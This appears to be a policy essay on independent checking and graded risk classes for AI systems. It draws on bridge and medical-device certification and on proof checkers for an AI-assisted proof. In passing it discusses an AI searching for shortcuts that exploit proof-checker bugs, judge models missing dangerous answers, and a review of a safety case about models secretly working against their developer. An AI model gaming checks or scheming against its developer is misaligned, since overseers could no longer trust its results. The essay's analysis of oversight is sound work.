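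Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case of an independent checker catching a false proof that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs. Both points are fair. Two separately written programs are unlikely to fail on the same honest proof by chance, as the experiment with missile programs suggested. But both are more likely to fail if an author, or an AI system searching for a shortcut, can look for a proof that exploits a gap in each checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

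Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote the checker and its proof under his close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) notes that the software that turns con-leche into a working program could still contain a bug. Breitner also produced a version in another language, Rust, because the same bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

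Claude also helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so an AI model helped produce both the proof and one of its checkers. That would be a serious problem with an ordinary judge model, but it matters much less here because anyone can run the other checkers, which don't rely on Claude's opinion of the proof or the checker it helped produce.

### What people still have to check

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in the code. People have to check that the statement is what they meant.

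Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. The obvious way to write this in Lean also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as meaningful, but it has no valid proof. A more dangerous mistake would be to write a true statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one, because its proof would pass every check.

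Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis takes only a couple of lines to state in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had examined those lines carefully. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. But a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. An error in any of them could change the statement's meaning.

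Sometimes the code leaves out the main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of those doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily assume so.

Some parts of an AI evaluation are precise enough for this kind of check. Sutherland confirmed byte for byte that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the Riemann proof were the official ones. An evaluator with access to a model's files could check the same way whether the version tested in September is the one released in November. A simple program could also have detected that one of the sixteen answers to Anthropic's survey was missing by counting them.

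No one has found a way to write "this model will not help anyone build a biological weapon" as a theorem. Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, what equipment they have and what they ask next. A person or a judge model has to assess that, and if the judge is another frontier model, it may well miss the same dangerous answer the developer's own model missed.

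## What would a graded scheme for AI look like, and would it work?

An engineer grading a concert hall mainly has to estimate how many people a collapse could kill, but someone grading an AI system also has to consider how soon people would notice a mistake and whether they could correct it.

### What should set the class?

The EU AI Act's Article 7 lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a new use to the high-risk list. The criteria include the intensity of the harm, the number of people affected, whether those people can opt out, whether a human can override the system, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome.

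The severity of a harm is separate from its scale. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a method for rating the actions of AI agents, gives the example of leaked passwords. An agent that sends them to a thousand people instead of one causes an equally severe kind of harm, but on a larger scale.

Reversibility may be the most important criterion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, ranks it first because it "converts an error into a cost". A technical fix isn't always enough, though. An office can restore a deleted email from a backup, but if an AI agent emails a stranger by mistake, the office can't undo the stranger's having read it.

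The same paper measures speed as the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. If an agent has two seconds to block a suspicious payment and a person needs five minutes, nobody can approve each decision, so somebody has to check the whole system beforehand.

Novelty and opacity affect how likely a mistake is to go unnoticed. Anyone can see whether a program has sorted invoices by date, but a doctor may not learn for months that a recommended treatment was wrong, and may never learn that another would have worked better.

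Averaging these criteria would be a mistake. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions of risk. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s averages about 1.2, which looks low-risk even if the 3 is for endangering lives. The framework therefore also uses the highest single score, much as EN 1990 puts a structure in the top class if just one kind of harm would be very great.

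An AI system's autonomy is a poor measure of how serious its consequences can be. An agent that tidies a photo library may act alone without hurting anyone, while a tool that only drafts credit reports can lead a lender to refuse a business a loan. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a method for testing AI in companies, uses a grid that rates systems on both autonomy and consequence, so the drafting tool still gets a thorough test. The strictest of its four levels adds deliberate attacks on the system, independent validation and monitoring while the system is in use.

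### How an AI system differs from a bridge

Someone checking a bridge knows its one location and main use, but a general-purpose model may write birthday poems in one office and summarise medical records in the next.

People also change models after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that an evaluation of an original model doesn't carry over to the versions that other people train from it and distribute. By contrast, a bridge owner who wanted to add a lane would have to bring in an engineer.

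Harm from AI can also be spread thinly across many people. Suppose a program ranks a million job applicants a year and wrongly drops one in a hundred, and each of those people loses €500 in wages before finding another job. The total loss is €5 million a year, the value of 25 of the farm stores in the earlier example. Yet no applicant has lost enough to prompt an inquiry, and most will never know about the mistake.

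AI systems are in some ways easier to test and correct than physical structures. A developer can test a model thousands of times before release and can often correct every copy it controls within a day, whereas an engineer can't repeatedly load a grandstand until it collapses or repair fifty bridges overnight.

### Should the class belong to the model, the use or the decision?

Classifying the model is attractive because there are few frontier models and one review could protect every later user. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains the appeal of classifying by training compute, the amount of computing used to make a model. Compute tends to rise with the model's ability, regulators can measure it fairly easily, and a high threshold exempts small companies.

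Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a worse guide to its abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and models of this kind do better when they get more time to think after training. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the computing that produced a model's artificial training data. If they classified models by dangerous abilities instead, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

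The case for classifying AI by its use is that the same output can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of an email about an urgent deadline that asks the reader to open a link. The model has no information about whether the link leads to a company form or a page that steals passwords. The developer would therefore have to stop the model from writing any emails to ensure that it never wrote a fraudulent one.

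A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of this but argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system. Safeguards against a model deceiving its users are a good example of the first kind. The users may be the people least able to detect the deception, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a tendency to deceive could emerge during training, before there is any use to classify.

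A scheme that classifies AI by its use can also cover too much. A Texas bill, HB 1709, covered AI that made decisions with a material effect on access to jobs and services. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a business that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

One proposal is to class the developer rather than its models, for instance by whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. This would cover risks that no model test can reveal, such as poor protection against theft. But it can't help a hospital decide how carefully to check a treatment system, and it isn't meant for specialised systems such as those that process insurance claims.

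The smallest unit a scheme could grade is a single action. If an agent reads a thousand files and deletes one database, only the deletion needs a second opinion. But someone has to build the program that separates safe actions from dangerous ones, and that program needs a check too. Reviewing decisions one at a time also misses harms that add up, since each of the 10,000 wrongly dropped applicants could look like an ordinary close call.

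*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls work on the model "upstream" safety and work on its context of use "downstream" safety. A sensible scheme needs both. It would class a frontier model by what people could do with it anywhere, and each serious use by the harm it could do in that setting. The checker would examine limits on single actions as one of the safeguards. A hospital would still need its own review even if the underlying model had passed one.

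### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is an illustration, not a rule that anyone has adopted. It has three classes:

- In Class 1, mistakes do little harm, and people can easily notice and correct them.
- In Class 2, a mistake can do lasting harm to someone's income, rights or health, or small mistakes can add up across many people.
- In Class 3, mistakes can kill or seriously injure people, or do great harm that nobody can reverse.

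For Classes 2 and 3, the developer or deployer proposes the class and an approving authority must agree, as with British bridges. The authority may raise the class if the technology is new, if people can't tell whether the output is right, or if the system acts too fast for anyone to step in.

| System | Class | Checker | Who appoints the checker | What the checker redoes | What reopens the review |
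|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summariser | 1 | The team that built or installed it | The team itself | Compares 100 summaries with recordings | Use in hearings or clinics, or permission to act on the summaries |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | 2 for one employer, 3 if much of an industry uses it | Other staff for Class 2, an outside organisation for Class 3 | A manager outside the hiring team for Class 2, the authority for Class 3 | Ranks a sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking, and tests copies with changed names and ages | A new model, a new kind of job, automatic rejections or adoption by many more employers |
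| System that recommends medical treatment | 3 | An outside organisation with medical expertise | The health authority, from a register and at a fixed fee | Tests it on records from hospitals the developer has never used | A new model, disease or patient group, new treatment guidelines or less supervision by doctors |
| New frontier model | 3 | An outside organisation with access to the model's internal workings | A public authority | Runs its own secret tests, repeats some of the developer's and attacks the safeguards | More training, weaker safeguards, more thinking time, new tools, release for download or a serious incident |

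The summariser's check takes little effort but is not very sensitive. Even if the team finds no serious error in 100 summaries, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. That rate is tolerable when the people who attended the meeting can correct the notes, but not when an employer uses the summary to dismiss someone.

The ranking tool changes class because reversibility depends on scale. If one employer's program wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can apply elsewhere, but if every employer in the industry uses the same program, the same fault will affect the applicant at each of them. The illustrative scheme is stricter than EU law, which will let developers assess tools like this themselves.

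For the medical system, the checker should have doctors choose a treatment for each test patient before they see the system's recommendation. If the system makes a dangerous recommendation once in a thousand cases, the checker needs about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The system stays in Class 3 even if a doctor makes the final decision, because a busy doctor may accept the recommendation without questioning it.

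The frontier model is in Class 3 mainly because nobody can list its uses in advance. Its checker also has to confirm that the developer releases the version that passed. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A graded scheme would publish the standard for the check, so developers would know beforehand what evidence they had to produce.

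### Are there enough qualified assessors?

The EU tried to expand outside assessment of medical devices quickly. Stricter rules took effect in 2021, and devices with older certificates had to get new ones. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines because the capacity of the notified bodies, which assess the devices, was "still not sufficient", according to the text of the regulation on EU Monitor. Makers of pacemakers and other higher-risk devices got until 31 December 2027, according to the British government's *Impact of extension of Medical Device Regulations transitional period*.

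By February 2026, 52 bodies had received about 32,900 applications and issued 18,010 certificates under the main regulation, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The gap between these figures doesn't show how many devices were still waiting, because one application can lead to several certificates and some applications were refused or withdrawn. Assessment was slow. Of the bodies that had certified both a manufacturer's quality system and its product, 51% typically took 13 to 18 months and 31% took 19 to 24 months.

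The assessors were not the only cause. Only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Of the 524 reasons bodies gave for refusing applications, only 30 were a lack of resources at the body.

Then the shortage turned into a surplus. Team-NB (2026), the notified bodies' association, reports that its members laid off staff in 2025 because manufacturers had suspended applications and postponed procedures. The number of employed assessors fell by 8% and subcontractors by 21%. Team-NB says its members now have "too many resources", but that training a new assessor takes 12 to 18 months, so they can't rehire quickly when the work returns. The association has an interest in showing that its members can cope, but the layoffs are hard to explain without a surplus.

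Hip implant assessors with spare capacity may not be able to assess AI. In October 2025, the same association warned that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act, *Euro Roundup* reported (Taylor, 2025). The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets bodies that already assess products assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect, so the bodies will need a full designation by then.

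Grading greatly reduces the number of assessors needed. Suppose five developers each release five frontier models a year, and each review takes ten people two months. Those reviews would need about 42 full-time assessors. If an outside assessor also had to spend two months on each of 10,000 less dangerous systems, that would take nearly 1,700 more people, or half the assessors that Team-NB's members employed in 2025. Outside checks for every ranking tool and chatbot are therefore probably unmanageable, but the frontier reviews are few enough to manage, even though they need rarer skills.

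The medical experience also suggests phasing in the classes on fixed dates, starting with the top one. If politicians keep moving the deadline, assessment firms will hire for a rush that doesn't come and then lose the people they trained.

### What would it cost to wait?

More than half of the EU's medical device companies have cut their product ranges to cope with the complexity of the new rules, according to a consultancy's study described in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. The study attributes the cuts to the rules as a whole, so it can't show how much outside checks contributed. But a patient who needed a dropped product is worse off, however thorough its assessment would have been.

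Delay therefore belongs in the earlier comparison of costs and benefits. If D is the harm done by waiting, the check is worthwhile when

p × c × L > K + D

If the treatment system would save 20 lives a year, delaying it for a 15-month review would lead to 25 deaths, and a three-month review would lead to five. A review expected to prevent ten deaths is therefore worthwhile if it takes three months but does more harm than good if it takes 15. The authority could reduce D further by letting a few hospitals use the system under close supervision during the review.

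Updates need a quicker procedure too. About 30% of the medical device applications (9,724) were for changes to existing certificates, and software changes much more often than a pacemaker does. A developer and its checker could agree beforehand on tests that a small update must pass, and reserve the full review for the changes in the table.

Assessors could also use AI to save time. RAPS's *Euro Convergence experts share insights on AI for submissions, conformity assessments* reports that experts at a 2026 conference said the manufacturer or authority using AI remains responsible for its accuracy. AI would suit a search for missing documents better than a judgement about safety, where the assessor's model might miss the same problems as the model under review.

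### Could developers just choose a low class?

Developers will be tempted to exempt their own systems from the high-risk rules. Under the Digital Omnibus, the developer determines a system's intended purpose, and a system intended only for convenience or better performance does not count as having a safety function. Developers that exempt themselves still have to register the system, and authorities can ask to see their reasons. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many developers expect.

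Outside assessors do challenge the class a manufacturer chooses. In the medical survey, 85 of the 524 reasons for refusal were that the manufacturer had misclassified the product or wrongly decided whether it counted as a device. But an assessor can only catch these errors in applications it receives, and a developer that puts itself in the lowest class never sends one.

A company can at least have a second person review the class. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for managing AI agents, the manager of the business line scores the possible harm and the chief risk officer has to countersign the score. An outside reviewer can go further and make a separate estimate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not secretly work against its developer. The company had not analysed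 how critical the hazard was, so the reviewers estimated this themselves from the severity of the harm, exposure to it and people's ability to control it. They recommend that reviewers always do this and compare the result with the developer's.

For Class 1, random inspections would probably be enough if the fines were high. If a developer saves €50,000 by choosing too low a class and has a 5% chance of an inspection, the fine has to exceed €1 million to make cheating unprofitable.

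### Who is to blame, and who is the client?

When an AI treatment system harms a patient, the developer may point to the assessor's certificate, the assessor may point to the developer's data, and the hospital may point to both. British bridge rules reduce this problem by having the designer and the checker each sign a certificate for their own work. An AI scheme could add a third certificate, signed by the hospital, confirming that it uses the system only for the patients and purposes the assessor covered.

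Developers need a similar division inside the company. The EU's code for general-purpose models separates risk ownership, oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. The person who owns the risk of a release should not also provide assurance that it is under control.

Assessors' dependence on their clients is harder to fix. According to Team-NB, some notified bodies may have to close if applications keep falling. An assessor in that position has a good reason not to upset a large manufacturer, even if its staff are honest and it is legally independent. The Gujarat trial suggests that combining random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements can help a lot. The illustrative scheme includes the first two for the medical system if the authority picks assessors at random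 from its register and collects the fee itself, but the scheme would also need money to recheck some of the assessors' work.

### What would assessors check against?

An engineer checking a bridge can use the Eurocodes, but the EU's standards for high-risk AI were still incomplete in October 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, that month and were still developing the rest. The Commission hadn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models.

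A quality management standard can help an assessor check whether a company investigates complaints about its ranking tool, but not determine how many good applicants the tool may reject.

Frontier developers mostly write their own standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside rule stopped them. ARI is campaigning for a federal law, and the developers would no doubt describe some of these changes differently. But a checker who only confirms that a company followed its own policy has to accept any change the company makes to that policy.

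Outside checks can start before there is a complete set of standards. An assessor can check whether a developer's evidence supports its claims, as METR did with Anthropic's survey. An authority could also begin with a short list of required tests and extend it after each incident. This would leave gaps, but British bridge checking grew in much the same way after the collapses around 1970.

### Should outsiders check before release or watch afterwards?

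Some harms only become visible in use. Suppose a ranking tool shortlists 10% of the applicants in one group and 9% of equally qualified applicants in another. An assessor needs about 13,500 applicants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Few assessors could afford to assemble a sample that large before release, but a tool that ranks a million people a year could provide one in about ten days.

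Misuse is also easier to spot afterwards. AI Snake Oil argues that an investigator who can see hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence than a model that must judge each request alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a widely used system constantly faces new attacks, so a company can't establish its safety once and for all. On this view, outside experts should spend most of their time on incident records, complaints and live data, and much less on predicting what a model will do.

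The argument is strong for the summariser and for ranking tools, but weaker for harms that nobody can undo. A hospital might learn through monitoring that its treatment system has killed three patients, but it would have been better to find the fault beforehand by testing the system on old records. Monitoring also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once people have downloaded a model, they can retrain it and run it without monitoring.

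Someone outside the company also has to do the monitoring. *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that Team-NB, a group of notified bodies, has objected to plans to relax the surveillance of medical devices after they go on sale. The bodies would lose work under these plans, but they would also lose a chance to find out which of their certificates were mistakes.

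GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes both external scrutiny before deployment and continued evaluation of harm afterwards. The two checks can support each other. Before the release of a system that recommends treatments, the assessor could set a limit, such as two dangerous recommendations in any 1,000 cases, and name the person who must switch the system off if it exceeds that limit. The hospital's records would then show whether the assessor's tests had been realistic, and the assessor could improve them before assessing the next system.

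The balance between checks before release and checks afterwards should depend mainly on reversibility. The summariser needs little more than a button for reporting mistakes. The ranking tool needs a modest check before release and regular outside analysis of its results. The treatment system needs a thorough check first and a gradual introduction. For a frontier model that anyone will be able to download, nearly all the checking has to come before release, because nobody can recall it afterwards.
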